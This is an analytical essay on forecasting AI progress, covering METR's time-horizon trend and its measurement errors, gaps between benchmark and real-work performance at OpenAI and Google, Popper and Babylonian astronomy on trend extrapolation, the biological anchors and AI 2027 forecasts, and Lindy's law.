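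There is also evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. The report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If that is right, at least two causes are now pushing the trend in opposite directions, and a line through past horizons cannot show which will have the larger effect.

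### Errors in the human times

METR's horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks, and those times are uncertain. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had measured human times. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it hired lacked the prior knowledge of the projects that someone doing the same work in their daily job would have.

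ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

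The doubling time is more stable because of how logarithms work. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor *c*, then

log₂(*c* × horizon) = log₂ *c* + log₂ horizon,

so the whole line moves up or down and keeps its slope. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it shifts the date at which models reach a given length of task by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, recent models have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time is shorter. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

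The fitting method can also affect estimates for recent models more than those for older ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its calculation. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less. Results become more sensitive to such choices as models solve more of the suite. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, so researchers have to extrapolate the success curve before they can extrapolate the trend. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the January suite.

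People who need dependable agents often prefer the 80% horizon. But METR's curve has only two adjustable constants, so the same slope has to describe success on both easy and hard tasks. As METR (2026) acknowledges, getting better at tasks a model usually fails can flatten the whole curve and so shorten its 80% horizon.

### Equal multiples and equal steps

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether both increases make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, and compared it with how long the task takes humans.

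Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain. A curve with this flat stretch predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight-line assumption did, with most of the improvement for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

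Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on this suite well, and the doubt is about its labels in minutes and hours. The flat stretch can't explain away the acceleration, because the Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index, which don't use human times, also sped up.

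Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. The Celsius scale does, because one degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on it. Forecasters can therefore predict when models will do 80-hour tasks without being able to say whether AI in general is improving exponentially.

### Tasks longer than a week

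The relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty is roughly a straight line for tasks of up to about a day, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay that way for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again beyond that point, a small gain in ability would produce a sudden jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. Neither change would be visible in the data until models reached tasks of that length.

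Cotra suggests that difficulty might level off as tasks get longer, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share a typical one-hour task, such as finding the fault behind a failed test, because each action depends on the ones before it. A month-long project is easier to split up, and a project that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces. METR already excludes the clearest cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task.

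If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding they never completely write down. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this understanding might take two months.

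## AI results on tests and in real work

A time horizon of 40 hours describes how well AI agents do on METR's tasks. An employer who wants to give an agent a week of work needs to know how well it would do on the employer's own tasks, which may be very different. In autumn 2026, data from inside OpenAI and Google made it possible to compare performance on METR's tasks with performance in real work.

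### How benchmark tasks are chosen

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified. This makes the comparison with people fair, because the agent and the human start from the same instructions and neither needs prior knowledge of a project. METR also designs the tasks so that a program can check the results, which makes testing practical because no one has to grade about a thousand runs per model by hand.

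People who already know a project work faster than the newcomers METR timed. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin reports that when METR gave contractors some problems from its own software, METR's engineers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. A task that counts as five hours on METR's chart might therefore take an experienced employee an hour or less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* lists other ways the tasks are easier than real work. Agents rarely have to conserve a limited resource, a single mistake is rarely fatal, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and there is no one to negotiate or compete with. METR's researchers rated the "messiness" of their tasks on 16 such factors. On the messier half, none of the models tested by early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.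 However, the researchers found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy tasks and less messy ones.

The choice of tasks can also affect how fast progress looks. Developers tend to pick tasks that current models can't do but newer models might manage in a year or two. This leaves out work where nobody expects quick progress. Automatic checking also favours the kinds of work that suit reinforcement learning.

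Some tasks may also have leaked into the training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its largest source. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public.

### Judgment tasks and freelance projects

In November 2026, METR added tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models made some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and METR had only a few tasks of this kind.

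*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgment by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the 60% score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so the test shows no sign that newer models have better research judgment.

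Models have improved much faster on paid freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

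These projects are closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks are, because clients paid for them and success means matching a professional. But a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, and the freelancer usually knows little about the client's business. The index is therefore weaker evidence of how AI would perform in jobs that depend on years of experience in one company.

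### Task length inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured agents' success rate on tasks that its own researchers gave them. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out and marks it as a success or a failure. The analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI then groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It doesn't time people doing the same work, whereas METR does so for many of its tasks.

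The September report counted some successes that involved human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI revised the method for a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), and estimated how often agents finished without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

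| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated to agents during those months. If they learned which tasks agents do well, agents would succeed more often even without better models, but if they started delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' progress.

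Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If success varies this much within one company's research staff, another employer can't use a single time horizon to predict how well agents will do its own work.

METR's success curve still allows a rough estimate of the horizon from the OpenAI figures. The estimate assumes that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. In October the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 for one doubling of length. Extending that slope to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is much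 less certain because it is far shorter than any task in the table.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety and security report on one of its models, finds no significant acceleration in the company's AI research and development as a whole. It reports that AI is automating some parts of the work but that people remain involved.

### Naam's comparison

The investor and author Ramez Naam used data from Google and OpenAI to argue that METR's chart and forecasts based on it are badly misleading. He compared horizons at 80% success. Faisal reports that for real work, Naam used about nine minutes at Google, based on data from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

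For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam used estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. The estimates for the matching models were about nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, which is 41 times Google's. By the same comparison, the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, was more than 100 times too high.

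Naam also compared the companies' figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios are larger partly because they compare different models, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are better measures of the gap between tests and work.

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Converting a score on many benchmarks into hours adds error, especially for horizons beyond the 16 hours that METR's January suite could reliably measure. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 to remove the gap at OpenAI. A comparison that doesn't use the index also shows a large gap. METR's November update put the 50% horizon of leading models at about 40 hours, 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated above from OpenAI's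 figures.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This could affect the estimate of 26.7 hours, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with estimates for those same models. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because the company has not published any as detailed as OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude. Outsiders can check little else because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

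The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. Benchmark developers check that their tasks have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to do something impossible, such as find a bug that doesn't exist. Agents would then fail some tasks of every length, which would sharply lower the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes.

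That would still leave a large gap. An 80% horizon of nine hours would mean agents succeed at more than 80% of the possible tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 35% of all tasks of that length, so at least 56% of those tasks would have to be impossible, which seems unlikely for work that researchers chose to delegate.

Differences in how OpenAI and METR estimate human time could explain more of the 33-fold gap. METR's chart relies largely on newcomers' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, OpenAI would count the same work as much shorter. In METR's test with its own engineers, the difference was a factor of 5 to 18, which would account for much of the gap. That test covered only a few problems in one codebase, so the true factor could be quite different. If this explanation is right, METR's chart still overstates how much of an experienced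 employee's time an agent can save, but the agents are not much worse at real work than at tests.

### Lower levels and slower growth

Critics of METR's chart often claim both that agents can do less in real work than on tests and that they are improving more slowly in real work. The first claim has strong support. OpenAI's data, the Remote Labor Index, METR's judgment tasks and the results on messy tasks all show agents doing worse when the work is less tidy. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

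A trend that holds only on a test suite is a little like a Babylonian forecast of a solar eclipse, which could give the right date without showing where it would be visible. An employer who reads METR's chart may know roughly when agents will do week-long tasks, but not whether they will do them in a particular office. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can now calculate where an eclipse will be visible, while no such calculation exists for AI and workplaces. Also, an ability that first appears on tests may reach the office a year or two later, but an eclipse that misses Babylon does not arrive there afterwards.

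The length of the delay depends on the second claim. If agents improve equally fast on tests and in real work, the delay stays the same. The 18-fold gap at 50% success equals just over four doublings, or about 15 months at METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling. If progress in real work is slower, the delay gets longer every year.

Naam argues that it is slower. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far less from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Applying the same success curve to OpenAI's published figures for March and October seems at first to support him:

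| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the success curve. METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons, so if the difference at OpenAI lasts, real work would depart from the tests in an important way.

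But the calculation is too fragile to establish that. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the doubling times would be 3.6 months at 50% success, the same as METR's, and 4.5 months at 80%. Those two percentage points would remove most of the evidence for slower growth, and the mix of tasks could easily have shifted the result by that much.

Other evidence is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several other kinds of work, though at different levels. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Neither result fits a general slowdown outside software benchmarks. The TASTE results suggest slow progress, but in one narrow kind of judgment.

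Witkin argues that METR's doubling time is too short. He thinks experts would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the longest tasks on METR's chart are shorter than they look. ErnestScribbler's concern about stronger professionals on harder tasks suggests instead that the doubling time is too long, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

The data therefore support the claim that the level is lower but leave open whether growth is slower. The growth rate matters most to employers who need dependable agents. Starting from 16 minutes, an 80% horizon in OpenAI's research work would reach 40 hours in a little over two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, but would take more than eleven years if it doubled every 19 months.

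## Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

We can't tell from past results alone which trend AI agents will follow in real work. Some critics go further and say that nobody should extend such a trend without explaining what drives it. In 2026, one called this practice mysticism, arguing that forecasters who don't know what is happening or why can't claim to know what will happen next. The physicist David Deutsch has made a similar complaint. He wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would stop them from explaining what they are meant to explain.

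The critic's example was Anthropic's revenue, which grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to an annual rate of about $30 billion in 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times the current output of the world economy. Something will stop the trend well before then, but the revenue figures don't show what will stop it or when.

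The example discredits a six-year forecast, but a forecast for next year could still be good. In the backtests on chips, solar panels and other technologies, simple formulas gave useful forecasts several years ahead, with errors of roughly predictable size. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses for centuries with no known explanation. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that unexplained regularities never give good forecasts, but more plausible if it means that someone who doesn't know why a regularity holds has little basis for deciding how far ahead to trust it.

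### Prediction without understanding

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used Babylonian astronomy to argue that a technique for forecasting events is quite different from a theory that explains them. He and June Goodfield developed the contrast in their history *The Fabric of the Heavens*. As Science 2.0 summarizes it, the Babylonians predicted very well because they kept careful records and were skilled at mathematics, but they couldn't explain why their predictions worked. The Greeks cared most about explanation and for a long time predicted badly.

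Toulmin and Goodfield trace the difference to politics and employment. Mesopotamia was part of one large empire or another for centuries, and its rulers always wanted a reliable calendar and skilled divination, so professional astronomers had steady work and archives preserved their records. The Greek cities were independent and had no such archives or profession. Their philosophers were mostly men of leisure, who met Egyptian and Mesopotamian myths that conflicted with their own and had to decide what to believe. Toulmin and Goodfield warn against overstating the contrast.

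If the contrast is even roughly right, people can predict or explain without doing both. Explanation became useful for forecasting later, when it let Ptolemy make local forecasts that no count of past eclipses could provide.

### Popper on eclipses and revolutions

Karl Popper thought the success of eclipse prediction had misled people about what they could predict in human affairs. He was criticizing historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which social scientists can forecast its course. According to *Revisiting Popper*, he observed that historicists were greatly impressed by how far ahead astronomers could forecast the planets' positions using Newton's theory.

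Popper made his case in the essay "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes the argument. Science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An eclipse forecast is unconditional, and astronomers can make it because they combine conditional predictions with the knowledge that the conditions are in place. Over long periods this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", meaning that little from outside disturbs them, the way they work stays the same, and they keep returning to earlier states. The solar system qualifies because it repeats itself and vast empty space separates it from everything else. Popper thought such systems were very rare in nature, and he was sure that modern society was not one of them.

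Unlike the forecasters Popper describes, Babylonian astronomers had no law of motion and no way to check that the solar system was isolated. Their count of eclipses worked because the Sun and Moon meet Popper's conditions whether or not the forecaster knows it. His conditions therefore concern the system, and an explanation helps mainly by showing which systems meet them. Even the Sun and Moon meet them only approximately, since the saros drifts slowly and eclipses do not recur perfectly.

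In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) Popper added that people confuse trends with laws. A law applies wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend describes what happened over one stretch of history. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it can't support an unconditional prediction. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. Processor clock speeds fit his description, since they rose only while engineers could keep lowering the voltage. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful, but he argued that they need explaining.

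An explanation does not guarantee a forecast, however. *Revisiting Popper* gives the example of a young planetary system full of orbiting debris. Physicists know the forces at work, but there are too many bodies for anyone to predict how the system will develop.

### AI progress under Popper's conditions

AI progress depends on outside conditions, including investment, chip supply and government policy, and forecasts of AI progress can affect all of these. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. They quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

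A forecast can also help to make itself wrong. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this forecast to argue for an urgent pause in development. If governments and companies agree to a pause, the date will be wrong because people believed it. The group allows for this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, which makes its forecast a conditional prediction of the kind Popper thought legitimate.

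The pace of AI progress is not stationary either. The time horizon doubled about every seven months in the record up to early 2025, and about every 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. METR also thinks AI is now causing much of the acceleration at Anthropic. A quantity that affects its own growth rate is unlikely to grow at a constant rate, although a forecaster can try to model how the rate will change.

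The biggest difference between AI trends and eclipses is that a saros forecast predicts an event much like ones already observed, while a trend forecast predicts a value that has never occurred. If the longest time horizon on record is 40 hours, a forecast of 80 hours is about tasks that no model has yet done reliably. An obstacle that affects only tasks longer than 40 hours would not show up in the data.

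A run of correct predictions is better evidence that the next one will hold for the saros than for a growth curve. Each correct saros prediction tests nearly the same claim again, while each new point on a growth curve tests the curve at a new size. Ten correct doublings are therefore only indirect evidence about the eleventh. Even the Babylonian scheme failed when eclipses slowly drifted into positions it had not covered.

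Technology forecasters partly get around this problem by looking for a growth rate that recurs. The price of solar panels reaches new lows, but the yearly percentage fall can stay about the same. Farmer and Lafond's formula depends on this stability, and their backtests suggest that the rate is steady enough to be useful for many technologies. The growth rate of AI time horizons has been much less stable, and the record covers only seven years.

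Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future of society, because it depends on what people discover and nobody can know a discovery before making it. This applies directly to AI, where progress depends heavily on discovering new training methods. But forecasting how fast a field advances doesn't require knowing what its researchers will discover. In 1965 Moore could not have described the inventions that would sustain his trend line, yet it stayed right for ten years. Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of discoveries but leaves open whether their pace is predictable, and a 2020 forecast of AI progress got that pace wrong.

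### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on when AI would match human abilities, a point many forecasters call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI and when developers would have that much, rather than extending a trend in past AI achievements.

It is called *biological anchors* because Cotra estimated the computing power needed from a weighted average of five biological reference points. One was the computation a human brain performs. Another was the total computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had needed about 10²³.

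The supply of computing power grows for two reasons. Developers buy more chips and get more operations for their money, and researchers find algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer operations. The product of the two is called effective compute. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, then

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available now) / log *g*.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's report with later developments. The report came fairly close on spending and the price of computing. But it projected that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra expected.

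To reach the mistaken estimate, Cotra started from a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then reduced that rate, reasoning sensibly that progress towards AGI should be slower because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they could on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that the measured rate can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which most of the gains had already come, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier.

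The table below shows how much this number matters. It gives the time effective compute would take, growing at a constant rate, to increase a trillionfold, which is roughly the increase the report had to cover. The first three rows use the growth in physical computing power that Cotra's figures imply, about 2.8-fold a year, and the last uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
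|---|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra's estimate) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 68% (the AlexNet trend, unadjusted) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| 200% (later estimate) | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 200%, with Epoch AI's figure for computing power | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the algorithm figure alone removes most of the error. Even the plain AlexNet trend would have been more accurate than Cotra's adjusted figure, so in this case reasoning about causes made the forecast worse. Cotra's full model, which was more complicated than this calculation, gave a median date of 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI helping with AI research, which moved the date to 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures, it gave 2030.

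The report's causal structure has held up well, since more computing power and better algorithms did drive progress after 2020. The mistake was in a trend that Cotra had to extrapolate, and Cotra acknowledged in the report that this was the part she had researched least. A causal model of this kind still depends on extrapolation, but of several trends instead of one, any of which may not continue. Having separate inputs did let Crox compare each one with later data, find the one that was wrong and run the model again. Someone who had only extrapolated from past achievements would have known that the forecast was wrong but not why.

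Cotra's other mistake was overconfidence. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that it treated key quantities, including the rate of algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers. Using a range for each would have produced a wider range of dates that better reflected the uncertainty.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

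The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop up to and beyond human level. (Alexander is therefore not a neutral judge of AI forecasting.) The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later than the title led many readers to believe. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the story.

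One of the models behind the scenario extended METR's time horizon trend until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with one choosing six weeks and another ten years.

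They also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the accelerating curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which can never exceed 45 months, however large *n* is. The table below compares the two shapes, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. It leaves out a further part of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research.

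| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

On the accelerating curve, raising the required horizon 80-fold delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. The forecast therefore depends much more on the curve's shape than on what the AI must be able to do, and the group had only brief arguments for that shape.

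In 2025 a computational physicist published a long criticism of the model, showing that another accelerating curve with the same number of adjustable constants fitted METR's 11 data points just as well. By 2030 the group's type of curve gave an infinite time horizon, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The critic also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than one of the forecasters believed. This check was useful because a model that includes a cause still needs to be tested against the past. The group accepted several points and changed its work.

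The AI Futures Project then revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

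By August the group had become dissatisfied with basing the model on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by finding how long the extra speed takes to double. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, for example, the extra speed would be 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, making them five times as fast. The new measure is closer to what the group wants to predict, but the method is still trend extrapolation.

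Less than three months later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, a multiplier that high by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They changed their forecasts sharply, and all of them now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027.

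Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways. They extended various recent trends and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also used their causal model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026.

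The rough agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several depend on the same recent information about one company. METR's own estimate of the pace was also very uncertain. Selecting simulations that match the new figure means relying on a small, unusual subset of runs from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. If the model's structure is at fault, choosing different runs won't correct it.

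The causal model still had one advantage over most of the simple trend lines, because it could calculate what would happen if AI kept speeding up its own development by automating more AI research. That calculation may be wrong, but extending the recent pace in a straight line means assuming that the effect will grow no further.

### Lindy's law

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander offers a rule for forecasters who don't trust any causal model. He agrees with the common remark that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape, or sigmoid, but says that people constantly expect the bend too soon. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school predicted that METR's time horizons would flatten,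 and the next model released was well above their curve.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law when nothing else is known about a process. The law says that the process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He asks the reader to imagine walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

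The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the process. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the process is *p* years old, it will last at least *f* more years only if that share is no more than *p* / (*p* + *f*), so

chance of lasting at least *f* more years = *p* / (*p* + *f*).

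Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old.

| Further years | Chance that the trend lasts at least this long |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 63 | 10% |

The first row matches Alexander's 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. He says to expect seven more years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average of this distribution is infinite because the chance of the trend lasting a very long time falls so slowly. The forecast is also extremely imprecise, with a central 90% range of about four months to 133 years.

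A bigger problem is deciding when the trend began, which the rule doesn't specify. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and his article on biological anchors points to a change in time horizons around 2024. Counting from then, the trend is about two and a half years old. The median time remaining falls from seven years to two and a half, and the chance that the trend ends within two years doubles to 44%.

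The assumption that we are observing a trend at a random moment in its life is also doubtful. People usually start asking how long a trend will last once it has become striking, which may be early or late. Alexander's examples of premature pessimism are also a selection, and his article includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h.

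Knowing the cause can make a forecast much more precise, as the eclipse series Solar Saros 133 shows. The series began in 1219, so in 2026 it was 807 years old. Lindy's law gives a median remaining life of 807 years, with a 90% range from 42 years to more than 15,000. An astronomer who knows how fast the eclipses drift past the node can calculate that the series will end in 2499, after another 473 years. Lindy's law gives a 37% chance of an end by then, so it is consistent with the calculated date, but its range is too wide to be of much use.

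Lindy's law is most useful as a check on people who are sure that a trend is about to end or that it will last for decades. Alexander acknowledges that a full understanding of the process is the best guide. He wants anyone who predicts that AI will stop short of some level to explain why with a model, or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

Even a forecaster who knew how long a trend would last might be tracking the wrong thing. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent. But Erdil thinks it fails for tasks that AI can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend, and he expects most of the future economic gains to come from those tasks.

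Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed later AI would be a better version of current AI. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could write out as rules, which deep learning soon made false. A few years later, a popular book described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fitted the systems of the time but not later ones that write text and programs. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions.

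Erdil thinks a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu repeats the mistake. Acemoglu expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the roughly 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of those, or less than 5% of all tasks, would be worth the cost. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for AI that can do many new kinds of work.

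Erdil would start instead from how hard a task is, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs had passed that level by 2025. AI still couldn't do everything people do, so he concluded that it lacked algorithms as good as the brain's.

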